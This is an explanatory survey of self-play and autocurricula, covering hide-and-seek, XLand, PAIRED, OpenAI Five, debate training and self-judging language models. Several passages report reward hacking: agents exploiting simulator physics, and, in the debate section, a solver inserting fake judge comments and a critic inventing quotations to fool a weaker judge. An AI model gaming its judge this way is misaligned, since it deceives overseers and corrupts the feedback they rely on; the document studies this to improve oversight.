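| Kick and Defend | Kick a ball through the goal, or keep it out | Kickers feinted before shooting, and defenders blocked with arms and legs |

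Agents gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a loss, with no separate reward for ducking or feinting. Sidestepping works in sumo because, under the rules, an agent that leaves the ring loses, and momentum keeps a charging opponent from stopping at once.

The result of the match was not enough to start the learning, because a humanoid that can't stand will never score by accident. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a temporary reward, s, for basics such as standing and moving towards the goal. At step t, the agent received

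r_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·R_t,

where R_t is the result of the match, paid only at the last step, and α fell from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10–15% of training. When the temporary reward stayed on for good, the kicker carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it, and the defender learned to stand but not to defend. Agents trained with the fading reward beat these agents clearly. The designers also gave successful defenders permanent bonuses for touching the ball and for staying on their feet, because the resulting play looked more realistic.

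The body also affected which past copies made useful opponents. In sumo, ants did best when they trained against copies from the whole of training, and humanoids did best against copies from the later half. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still an obstacle in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. Training against only the latest copy gave the worst results for both bodies.

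A humanoid trained in sumo was placed alone in simulated wind, which it had never encountered, to test whether its skills would transfer. It had 50 steps to settle, and then a gust hit it every 50 steps. It stayed up for an average of 372 out of 500 steps in the weakest wind and 123 in the strongest, compared with 179 and 95 for a humanoid trained only to walk.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Competitive Self Play*, says that the walkers fell over immediately, which exaggerates the difference. The comparison also favours the wrestler, because sumo gave it practice at being pushed and the walker had none. The test shows that training against an opponent can teach balance, but not that it does so better than random shoves during solo training would have.

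### Hide-and-seek, phase by phase

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gave agents objects to use. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in an arena with random walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move around, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. After that, the hiders received 1 point for each step on which they were all out of the seekers' sight and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite score.

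The agents went through six phases. The figure for the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Strategy | Games played by then | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Early in training | A reward that depends only on who can see whom |
| Hiders build forts | 25 million | Movable boxes, locks that seekers can't undo, and time to prepare |
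| Seekers climb in with ramps | 100 million | Movable ramps, and forts that are open at the top |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | 110 million | Ramps that hiders can lock before the seekers move |
| Seekers "surf" on boxes | 380 million | A locked ramp that still works as a ramp, and a quirk in how agents move |
| Hiders lock the boxes too | 458 million | Enough time to lock them before the seekers move |

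Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth phase to be the last. In the fifth, a seeker dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the fort. A person standing on a box cannot pull it along, because their feet push it back as hard as their hands pull it forward. The simulated agents could because they moved by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them.

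Agents also exploited other gaps in the environment, according to a list from OpenAI repeated by Packt, a technology publisher. Some hiders grabbed a box and kept running away with it until the designers added a penalty for leaving the play area. Others used errors in the contact physics to push ramps out of the arena. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The training algorithm reinforced these moves because they earned reward, just as it reinforced building a fort.

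In the sixth phase, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a hider working alone, and teams of three locked 36% more.

### What changed when the designers altered the world

Baker and colleagues varied the environment to see which features the sequence of phases depended on. With random walls, all six phases appeared even when each team had one member and there were always seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, teams of varying size reached only four phases, and single-member teams reached two. In some of the runs that stopped at two, the hiders used boxes as movable shields instead of building forts.

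In a simpler arena with one room in the corner, agents could lock boxes but not ramps. The hiders still learned to defend against the ramp by pulling it inside the room before blocking the doors. Removing one action therefore changed the defence but did not end the sequence of strategies there.

Another version rewarded hiders for eating food while nobody could see them. The food reappeared at random within a central square, so they needed a fort large enough to enclose the whole square. They learned to build one after 15 billion training samples when the square's side was a sixth of the arena's, and after 45 billion when it was a fifth. When it was a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort. A large fort might still have earned more reward, in which case training failed to find the better strategy.

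The designers were also wrong about the effect of a new rule. In a game where seekers collected food and hiders lost points for every piece taken, they expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and boxed them in. Without a penalty for going near the wall, this strategy appeared twice as fast, and one hider stayed in the trap with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders stayed in the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box.

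Some phases failed to appear because of the training method rather than the environment. Agents never reached the fourth phase when each training update used too few examples. They also failed to reach it, with the same amount of computation, when the network that estimates future reward during training received only what the agents observed. A run that never reaches a later phase is therefore weak evidence of a limit in the environment, unless the designers have also varied the training method.

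### Fort builders that could not build a shelter faster

Baker and colleagues then trained the agents further on each of five new tasks, which had the same controls and kinds of object. They compared these agents with untrained networks and with agents that had trained on a bonus for reaching rarely visited states.

| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
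| Lock boxes in a hidden order | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went each way | Slightly worse than the agents trained on the bonus |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained networks, but slower to learn |

The last result is the most surprising, since the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Agents from the first phase, before any tool use, also did about as well on the two construction tasks as agents from later phases. Memory did improve over training, with agents from the sixth phase scoring 20% better on the lock-and-return task than those from the first.

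Baker and colleagues think that the useful skills were hard to separate from the rest of the hide-and-seek policy. The evidence fits this explanation but does not test it directly. Smaller changes to the game caused fewer problems, and performance declined only gradually with up to six hiders or four ramps. Whether skills from games carry over to general reasoning is a separate question, because the tasks involved have much less in common.

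### Why an arms race can stall

Hide-and-seek is an example of an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with a one-player version of Go, in which the player tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones along the edge, and once the player has learned this, there is nothing more to learn. Adding an opponent turns the same board and stones into a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

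A learner in an autocurriculum tries new behaviour because its old behaviour has stopped working. It keeps choosing the actions it estimates will earn the most reward, but the other players change which actions those are. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". They hoped it might ease the "problem problem", their term for the labour of designing enough interesting environments by hand.

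However, they did not think competition guarantees an endless supply of new challenges. The players may settle at an equilibrium, cycle through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors, or forget how to beat old strategies, which can then return.

The final phase of hide-and-seek shows how an environment can run out of counter-strategies. If the hiders lock every ramp and box and shut themselves in, the seekers get the same score whatever they do, so they learn nothing from that outcome. A new phase would require a new object, a new action or another flaw in the physics. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies in this environment are limited and that agents will probably not get past the sixth phase.

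Leibo and colleagues suggest that people avoid cycles because culture gives them a long memory, which lets inventions accumulate. A pool of past opponents serves a similar purpose in self-play, but it can only preserve strategies that the environment already allows. In hide-and-seek, having old seekers in the pool would stop hiders from forgetting about ramps, but it would not add a ladder to the environment.

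### Varying the games as well as the opponents

XLand, a 3D environment from DeepMind, addresses this limit by generating new games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues) defines a task as a combination of a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. The world sets the terrain and the starting positions of players and objects. Players can carry objects and have one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player for three seconds.

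Goals combine simple statements about the world, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "my opponent can see me". A goal can have several options, each a list of statements that must all be true, and a player earns 1 point for every step on which at least one option is satisfied. In hide-and-seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen. Exactly one of them scores at every step, so the game is fully competitive. Giving both players the same goal would make it fully cooperative.

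*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) calculates that its environment, XLand, allows more than 10³⁷ two-player games, with goals built from three options of three statements each, drawn from about 200 possible statements. Terrain of 9 by 9 tiles adds more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. These counts overstate the variety of skills, since holding a purple sphere and holding a yellow one count as different goals. Every goal is about being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it, and the controls and physics never change. XLand has no permanent locks, so its version of hide-and-seek cannot produce the fort defences that Baker and colleagues saw.

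The agents trained on 700,000 games while a generator kept adjusting the tasks to their performance, which worked much better than drawing tasks uniformly. Without further training, the agents then scored at least some reward in every test task that people could solve. They also did well at hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which the designers had kept out of training. An agent can earn some reward by spending just one step in the right state, so the results of further training are a stronger sign of useful skill. About 30 minutes of it on a new task greatly improved the agents' scores, while training from scratch often failed completely.

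### Choosing worlds by regret

A generator needs a way to choose which worlds to use. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) call this problem unsupervised environment design. The developer leaves some of an environment's settings open, such as the positions of obstacles in a maze, and an algorithm fills them in.

Random settings rarely produce a proper maze, because scattered blocks seldom line up into walls. An adversary that tries to minimise the learner's reward has the opposite problem, since it can simply wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, adds another learner, the antagonist, on the adversary's side. The adversary receives the regret,

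regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist),

where U is the total reward in the maze and the protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train. In practice, each agent makes several attempts, and PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best.

Suppose an agent scores 0 if it fails to reach the goal and closer to 1 the faster it gets there. The adversary can choose between a maze with a sealed-off goal and one with a long, winding route to the goal.

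| | Sealed maze | Winding maze |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist's three scores | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Protagonist's three scores | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Antagonist's best | 0 | 0.8 |
| Protagonist's average | 0 | 0.3 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.5 |

An adversary rewarded only for lowering the protagonist's score would choose the sealed maze, where the average is 0 instead of 0.3. PAIRED's adversary chooses the winding maze because the antagonist has shown that it can be solved. Once the protagonist scores 0.8 there every time, and if the antagonist hasn't improved too, the regret falls to 0 and the adversary has to find a harder maze.

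True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible policy. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret gives an agent that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that a single policy can succeed in all those environments and that every success scores well above every failure. PAIRED has to replace the best possible policy with an antagonist that is still learning. If neither agent can solve a maze yet, the maze's estimated regret is 0, as it would be if the goal were walled off.

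Taking the best of several attempts can also inflate the regret estimate. If two equally good agents each score 0.8 on half their attempts and 0 on the rest, the estimated regret is usually about 0.4, although neither has anything to learn from the other. An adversary can therefore earn reward from mazes where scores depend on luck.

Agents trained with PAIRED did better on new, hand-designed mazes than agents trained with random or purely hostile settings. PAIRED changes the world, whereas Alice could only set Bob tasks in a fixed one. But PAIRED's adversary can change only what the developer lets it change. If it can only move walls, maximising regret will never produce a door with a key. Newer systems generate whole environments for language-model agents, but *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds existing environments poorly suited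 to training several agents together.

### Taking actions away after training

*A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) reports the opposite experiment, which keeps the world unchanged but removes some of one player's actions halfway through training. Self-play then continues. The main test was Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player puts in one chip, receives a card and may pass or bet another chip. If the first player passes and the second bets, the first can call or fold.

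Kujur's measure of remaining choice adds up the decision points where the player still has at least two legal actions, each weighted by how often play reaches it. The opening decision occurs in every hand, so it counts as 1, while the decision to call or fold occurs in 47.3% of hands and counts as 0.473.

| Choices left to the first player | Remaining choice | Chips won per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to bet at the start, and whether to call | 1.473 | −0.034 |
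| Whether to call | 0.473 | −0.065 |
| None | 0 | −0.926 |

Even with perfect play, the first player loses 0.056 chips per hand. When the first player has no choices left, it always passes and then folds to any bet, so the opponent learns to bet every time. The learning method made 15% of the opponent's moves at random, and half of those were passes, so the opponent bet about 92.5% of the time. It won one chip on each hand it bet and averaged zero on the rest of the hands. The first player would therefore lose about 0.925 chips per hand, which is almost exactly the loss that Kujur measured.

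Most of the loss came from the opponent adapting. When Kujur froze the learned policy at the moment of the change, the restricted player lost only 0.141 chips per hand. Against a fixed opponent that played the original equilibrium, it lost 0.228. Training against a population of five policies with PSRO reduced the loss to 0.418, but the player still lacked the removed actions. Play returned to normal once those actions were restored.

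Kujur concludes that collapse occurs when a player has no choices left, and that a single decision the player sometimes reaches is enough to prevent it. The first claim is true almost by definition, as Kujur partly acknowledges, because a player without choices leaves the opponent an ordinary one-player problem. The second claim needs qualifying because the decision that remained in Kuhn poker happened to be the valuable one. The game has an equilibrium in which the first player never bets at the start, so removing that bet does not lower the player's expected winnings against a perfect opponent. In Kujur's formula, the benefit of a remaining decision depends on how much better the player can do by choosing there, so a choice between two bad options would do little to prevent collapse.

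Results from the other games support a threshold that depends on the rules as well as the number of choices. In matching pennies, a player limited to one side of the coin lost 0.851 per game, close to the maximum of 1. In a version of liar's dice with 24,576 distinct situations, a player who could no longer make claims still did well by choosing when to challenge. That player lost 0.524 per game only when forced to take the lowest legal action every time. Kujur also counts two larger poker games as collapses, but the restricted player could still fold or call, and lost only about 0.25 and 0.19 chips per hand in games where a player can lose 13 in one hand.

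Removing the option to cooperate from the repeated prisoner's dilemma did no harm, because players already defect in its standard equilibrium. In a cooperative matching game, limiting one player to a single action lowered the team's score only from 1.57 to 1.44. The same restriction did much less damage here than in a zero-sum game because the partner had nothing to gain from exploiting it.

### Football with a pretrained robot

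In September 2026, the robotics company Skild AI announced that it had trained a humanoid robot to play football through self-play. According to its paper *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the policy played against recent versions of itself, and its only objective was to score. After 140 years of simulated play, the policy had learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle. Skild then transferred it to a real robot.

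The system also relied heavily on its simulator and starting policy. The simulator, Nvidia's Isaac Sim, supplied the physics and allowed over a century of simulated play. The starting policy was S1, a model that Skild had trained on human videos, recordings from sensor gloves, remote control of robots and simulation. Bansal and colleagues' kickers needed a temporary reward for standing and walking. A pretrained model could replace that reward by making early goals more likely, but Skild says the policy could barely walk in its first simulated months and does not report a run without S1.

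Skild also gives no win rates, number of matches or comparison with other robots, so its account shows that the skills transferred to a real robot but not how well the robot plays. The transfer suggests that the skills did not depend on simulator errors like the one behind box surfing, because skills that did would have failed on a real pitch. Skild believes physical self-play will take robots far beyond human ability, and says it is extending the method to everyday tasks. Simulators for those tasks would need to model many more objects and materials accurately than a ball, a flat pitch and two robots.

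## What the scoring rule rewards and what it ignores

A Go program trained only on wins and losses gets the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by twenty. Suppose a safe move wins 99% of the time, with an average final margin of half a point, and a bolder move wins 97% of the time, with an average final margin of twenty points. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the safe move is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the bolder one 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so the program plays the safe move.

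Scoring only wins and losses is right for a player who only wants to win, but it leads to slack play late in the game. When the program is so far ahead that several moves all win for certain, each is worth exactly 1, even those that give up four or five points. Training then gives the program no reason to find the best endgame move, and someone who studies its games may pick up bad habits.

Counting the margin of victory as well as the win changes which move the program chooses. KataGo, the program that lost to the ring attack, gives some weight to both when it picks moves. Suppose, for illustration, that each point of margin adds 0.005. The safe move is then worth about 0.98 and the bold one 0.94 + 0.1 = 1.04, so the program plays the bold move. The weight has to stay small, because at 0.01 per point the program would choose a 20-point margin with a 90% chance of winning over a half-point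 margin with a 99% chance.

According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and the owner of every point on the board, which made training noticeably more efficient. A win or loss gives one noisy piece of information per game, while ownership of a full-size board gives 361. These predictions alone would not remove the slack moves, because they don't change the reward for winning.

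### Rewards along the way

A reward given only at the end of a game matches the goal exactly but gives little information about which moves mattered. Designers can add rewards for intermediate steps, at the risk of changing the goal. In Bansal and colleagues' work, for instance, the kicker carried the ball instead of kicking it when the reward for basic movement was never phased out.

One kind of intermediate reward avoids this risk. The designer picks a function Φ that rates how promising each state is, sets it to 0 at the end of the game, and adds

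γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole game, the discounted terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. That amount is the same however the agent plays, so the bonus can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In Go, a bonus of this kind for capturing stones would pay out at once and take the payment back by the end. A flat bonus for every capture would never take anything back, and could make a long losing fight more rewarding than a quick win.

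In a team, the designer also has to decide how to divide the reward. If the players share all of it, each player's reward depends on what the others did, so it is hard for a player to learn which of its own actions helped. If each player keeps what it earns, none is rewarded for giving up some of its own reward to help the others.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI combined a reward for winning with intermediate and shared rewards when it trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2 between June 2018 and April 2019. Two teams of five heroes fight across a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions for each hero. With a discount of 0.9993 per decision, which OpenAI used as a baseline in its experiments, a win 20,000 decisions away is worth less than a millionth of its full value, so the heroes also needed earlier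 rewards to learn from.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the rewards. The team wrote them at the start of the project from its knowledge of the game and hardly changed them afterwards. Some of them are listed below.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
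| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero that gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that made the kill |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero in the wrong place |

Killing an enemy carried a penalty because the kill also brought a lot of gold and experience, and the penalty kept the total reward from growing too large. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes of play. Before this reduction, a barracks was worth more than winning the game, but one that fell after 40 minutes was worth only 0.78.

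OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that equal gains cancelled out and the game between the two teams stayed zero-sum. Otherwise, both teams could have earned more by leaving each other alone and collecting gold.

A setting called team spirit, τ, controlled how much the heroes shared. If ρ_i is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero received

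r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄.

Suppose a hero can die to save two teammates who would otherwise both die, and consider only the penalties for dying. When τ is 0, the hero receives a penalty of 1 if it sacrifices itself and none if it stays alive. When τ is 1, every hero on the team receives a penalty of 0.2 if the hero sacrifices itself and 0.4 if the two teammates die instead. The sacrifice gives the hero the smaller penalty once τ is above about 0.83.

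OpenAI wanted τ to reach 1, meaning full sharing, but began training with a lower value. In small experiments on early training, heroes learned fastest at first with no sharing, and a τ of 0.5 did best once they were more skilled. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to do best later still but did not test that.

The program lost both of its games against professionals at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. It then played the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, so the figure probably overstates its dominance a little, but only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it.

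These results apply to a restricted version of the game people play. OpenAI Five supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and its matches excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought its items and chose which abilities to improve. Training with 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed early progress by only about 20%, which suggests that the pool was kept small mainly for convenience. But the test stopped long before expert level, where the extra heroes might have mattered more.

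In a smaller run, Berner and colleagues removed the intermediate rewards and rewarded agents only for the result of the game. They also raised the discount factor to 0.99996, so a win 20,000 decisions away kept about 45% of its value. The agents learned much more slowly but eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. They were weak at the start of games and better at coordinating fights near the end, closer to the only reward. Intermediate rewards were therefore not needed for competent play, though the run does not show whether agents could have reached a champion's level without them.

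Training with the intermediate rewards also missed at least one improvement. While looking into a failed change to the network, a team member found that setting 128 of its learned numbers to zero raised its win rate against the unmodified version to about 55%. Berner and colleagues think training never found this change because the modified network won more games but earned about the same total reward.

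### Why learning cannot correct its own feedback

OpenAI could discover that gap because it could compare the reward with the number of games won. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) considers a closed system, which receives nothing from outside once it is running. An outside observer judges the agent's performance, but the agent never receives that judgement. It learns instead from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic.

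Schaul argues that such an agent can master any skill the observer wants if three conditions hold. The feedback has to be informative and match the observer's judgement. The agent's experience has to cover everything the observer cares about. The system also needs enough computing power and memory. Schaul sets this last condition aside, assuming that both will keep growing.

Feedback is the condition that more training cannot repair. As Schaul writes, "what can self-correct is behaviour given feedback, but not feedback itself". An agent learns to avoid a bad move because it gets less reward for it, but an error in the reward produces no such signal. Suppose two designers build identical systems that reward proofs for looking right, though one wants true proofs and the other wants convincing ones. Both systems go through the same attempts, rewards and updates, so they produce the same agent,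 and the agent cannot learn from anything inside the system which designer it is working for.

People can easily overlook the outside help that a self-improving program receives. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, rewrote its own rules of thumb for solving problems. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, recount an old criticism that the program's success depended heavily on its user, who supplied feedback by interpreting the results and removing rules that led nowhere.

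Self-play can fail to cover a situation even when the scoring rule would judge it correctly. The rules of Go correctly score the capture of a ring of stones, but KataGo's games against itself hardly ever contained one. OpenAI Five had a similar problem with Roshan, a powerful creature at a fixed place on the map. Early agents always lost to Roshan and could have learned to avoid it permanently. OpenAI therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that even weak heroes sometimes beat it.

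Schaul's argument that sufficient feedback and coverage guarantee success is close to true by definition, since "sufficient" means good enough for the agent to succeed. The argument is more useful for working out why a system has stalled. His example is a closed system for mathematics. An agent writes proofs, a program checks them, and the agent earns +1 for each new proof of a statement on a fixed list. The agent can also store lemmas for later use. The observer only wants to know whether the system has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

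The reward in this example ensures that a proof is valid but doesn't measure whether it matters. An agent could earn as much for a routine result as for a deep one, and perhaps earn it again for a second proof of the same result. Whoever chooses the list therefore decides what is worth proving for the agent. Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, because a program can check the proofs.

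### Many narrow games

For tasks without such a checker, Schaul proposes language games, in which players exchange text under a set of rules and each gets a score at the end. Negotiation is one example. A single score that captures good use of language in general is hard to write, but one narrow game is much easier to score. The agent would therefore play many games, and a "meta-critic" would decide which to keep.

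The proposal allows feedback to be less precise. The meta-critic only has to judge whether a game has done more good than harm, rather than grade every sentence, and it can wait until the agent has played for a while. Spotting bad behaviour after it appears may well be easier than designing a game that rules it out.

But the meta-critic is also a source of feedback, and the agent cannot correct its errors either. Adding games helps with flaws that differ between games, because one game can penalise what another rewards by accident, but not with flaws that all the games share. If every score slightly favours confident answers, the agent will learn to answer confidently however many games it plays. The games can also be less varied than their number suggests, as they were in XLand.

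Schaul suggests choosing games using test tasks that represent what the observer wants. That would work, but the tasks have to come from outside the system. He also considers letting the agent invent its own games, but says it is an open question whether measures such as learning progress would keep that process on course.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) surveyed self-play with language models and found that studies cluster in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can verify the answer. This fits Schaul's account, although researchers may also choose those areas because results there are easier to publish and compare.

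### Two copies and a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as a way to get useful feedback from a judge who knows less than the debaters. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides who won. Each copy gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge should find it easier to follow the debate than to answer the question unaided.

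In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages of it that they quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side, and the training never used the correct answers.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained a "consultant", which argued for one assigned answer with no opponent. The consultant also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. They then compared several ways of presenting the arguments.

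| What the judge sees | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for either answer | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides. Replying to the opponent seems to have added little, since the judge was just as accurate after single-round debates, in which neither side could reply. That is a problem for the original argument, which relied on debaters refuting each other.

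Having an opponent in training changed what the models learned. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while trained consultants mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' gains also carried over much better than the consultants' to a judge they had never trained with. This is probably because an opponent cancels out some of the judge's weaknesses. If confident language impresses the judge, both debaters will use it and neither will gain, whereas a consultant keeps the whole advantage.

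### What a judge's errors teach

A judge that stays fixed during training is part of the environment, and players exploit its errors as the seekers in hide-and-seek exploited a quirk in simulated physics. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this with mathematics problems whose known answers were not used in training. One model played both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, the critic argued that it was wrong, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. If the solver earned r, the critic earned 1 − r.

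Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which was slightly higher at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. A solver trained with an answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning may therefore explain part of the delay in fooling the judge, but it is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak. A critic that did not learn alongside the solver brought no improvement.

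The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials with no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. This bias did not cancel out, since only the critic was writing objections. Kenton and colleagues had to penalise critiques above a limit of between 50 and 150 words. They think players will learn to fool the judge unless designers add restrictions like this. The limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

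Instructions made little difference compared with the reward. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and others to attack every solution as strongly as possible. Both groups learned to point out steps the solver had skipped and to quibble over the wording of the problem. Solvers told to give wrong answers gradually learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations and falsely accuse the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply nearly restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge, although the solver's replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for persuading the ordinary judge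 of the truth. The critic learned this slowly, even though it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained only for that. The judge probably changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently to reward good arguments reliably.

Other experiments from 2026 gave mixed results. Kenton and colleagues describe one by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. They also report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested debate without training the debaters, found a benefit only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a proof that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win. A varied jury may reduce that risk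 if its members make different mistakes.

### A model that judges its own research

The model in training can also be the judge, which leaves no separate source of feedback. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on open-ended research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. Its method, MASS, uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, in three roles. The model writes a plan that divides a task among copies of itself, the copies carry it out, and the model compares the result with its previous best and revises the plan. It then makes 18 attempts at each task with the best plan, ranks them by comparing pairs, and trains on the top 15. The newly trained model then repeats the process.

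Two stronger models from other companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared the finished work, so the final measurements did not depend on the model's own judgement. Their verdicts were never used in training. On three tasks that the model had not trained on, it won 53.9% of comparisons with the original model after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Agreement between its own verdicts and those of the outside judges also rose from 73% to 93%. However, GPT-5.5 had written the tasks, and both judges were language models, which may share preferences with the model they were judging.

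Public benchmarks offer a harder test, because some of them do not use a model as the judge.

| Benchmark | How it assesses the work | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench | Two outside models grade a research paper | 1.58 out of 10 | 2.40 out of 10 |
| AstaBench | An outside model checks a report and code against a list | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| ScienceAgentBench | A program runs the code and checks its output | 28.8% | 31.7% |
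| DSBench | A program compares predictions with hidden answers | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Hidden tests | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Hidden tests | 62.6% | 61.1% |

The largest gains came from finishing more of the work. On MLR-Bench, where a missing paper scores 0, the number of papers delivered rose from 31 to 50 out of 60, while their average grade fell from 3.07 to 2.88. On AstaBench, the number of reports delivered rose from 60 to 91 out of 120, and their average score also fell. The later model may have finished harder tasks, so the lower averages do not prove that its work got worse. Delivering more reports is a real improvement, but whether it has delivered a report is one of the easiest things for a model to check in its own work.

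Scores fell slightly on the two coding benchmarks with hidden tests. Becoming a better judge of research reports did not make the model better at fixing software. The coding tasks were further from the training tasks, though, so the results don't show that self-judgement failed there.

*SCOPE* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the model as the judge, so the judge cannot drift during training, though it keeps any errors it started with. One copy sets open-ended tasks based on documents, another attempts them, and the frozen copy grades the answers against written criteria. This matched the results of training on about 9,000 selected prompts with criteria written by a leading model. Once the criteria were specific and tied to the document, using a larger model to write them or grade the answers helped little.

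## Language models that write their own tasks

A language model that writes its own exercises also needs answers to check its solutions against. A judge can supply them but will sometimes be wrong. For some exercises, a computer can work out the answer instead. The simplest case is a question about what a program does, because running the program gives the answer.

### The Absolute Zero loop

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model is both the proposer and the solver of tasks. The model writes a short Python program and an input for it, and Python runs the program and records the output. The model then has to supply whichever of the program, input or output is missing.

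| Task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | Compares it with the recorded output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input | Runs the program on that input and compares the outputs |
| Induction | Some pairs of inputs and outputs, and a short description | A program | Runs it on pairs the solver has not seen |

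Suppose the program adds the squares of a list of numbers and the input is [1, 2, 3], so Python records 14. In deduction, the solver must answer 14. In abduction, it may answer [3, 2, 1], because that list also gives 14. In induction, it gets pairs such as [1, 2] and 5 and must write a program that fits them. A program that only lists the answers to those pairs will fail on the hidden ones.

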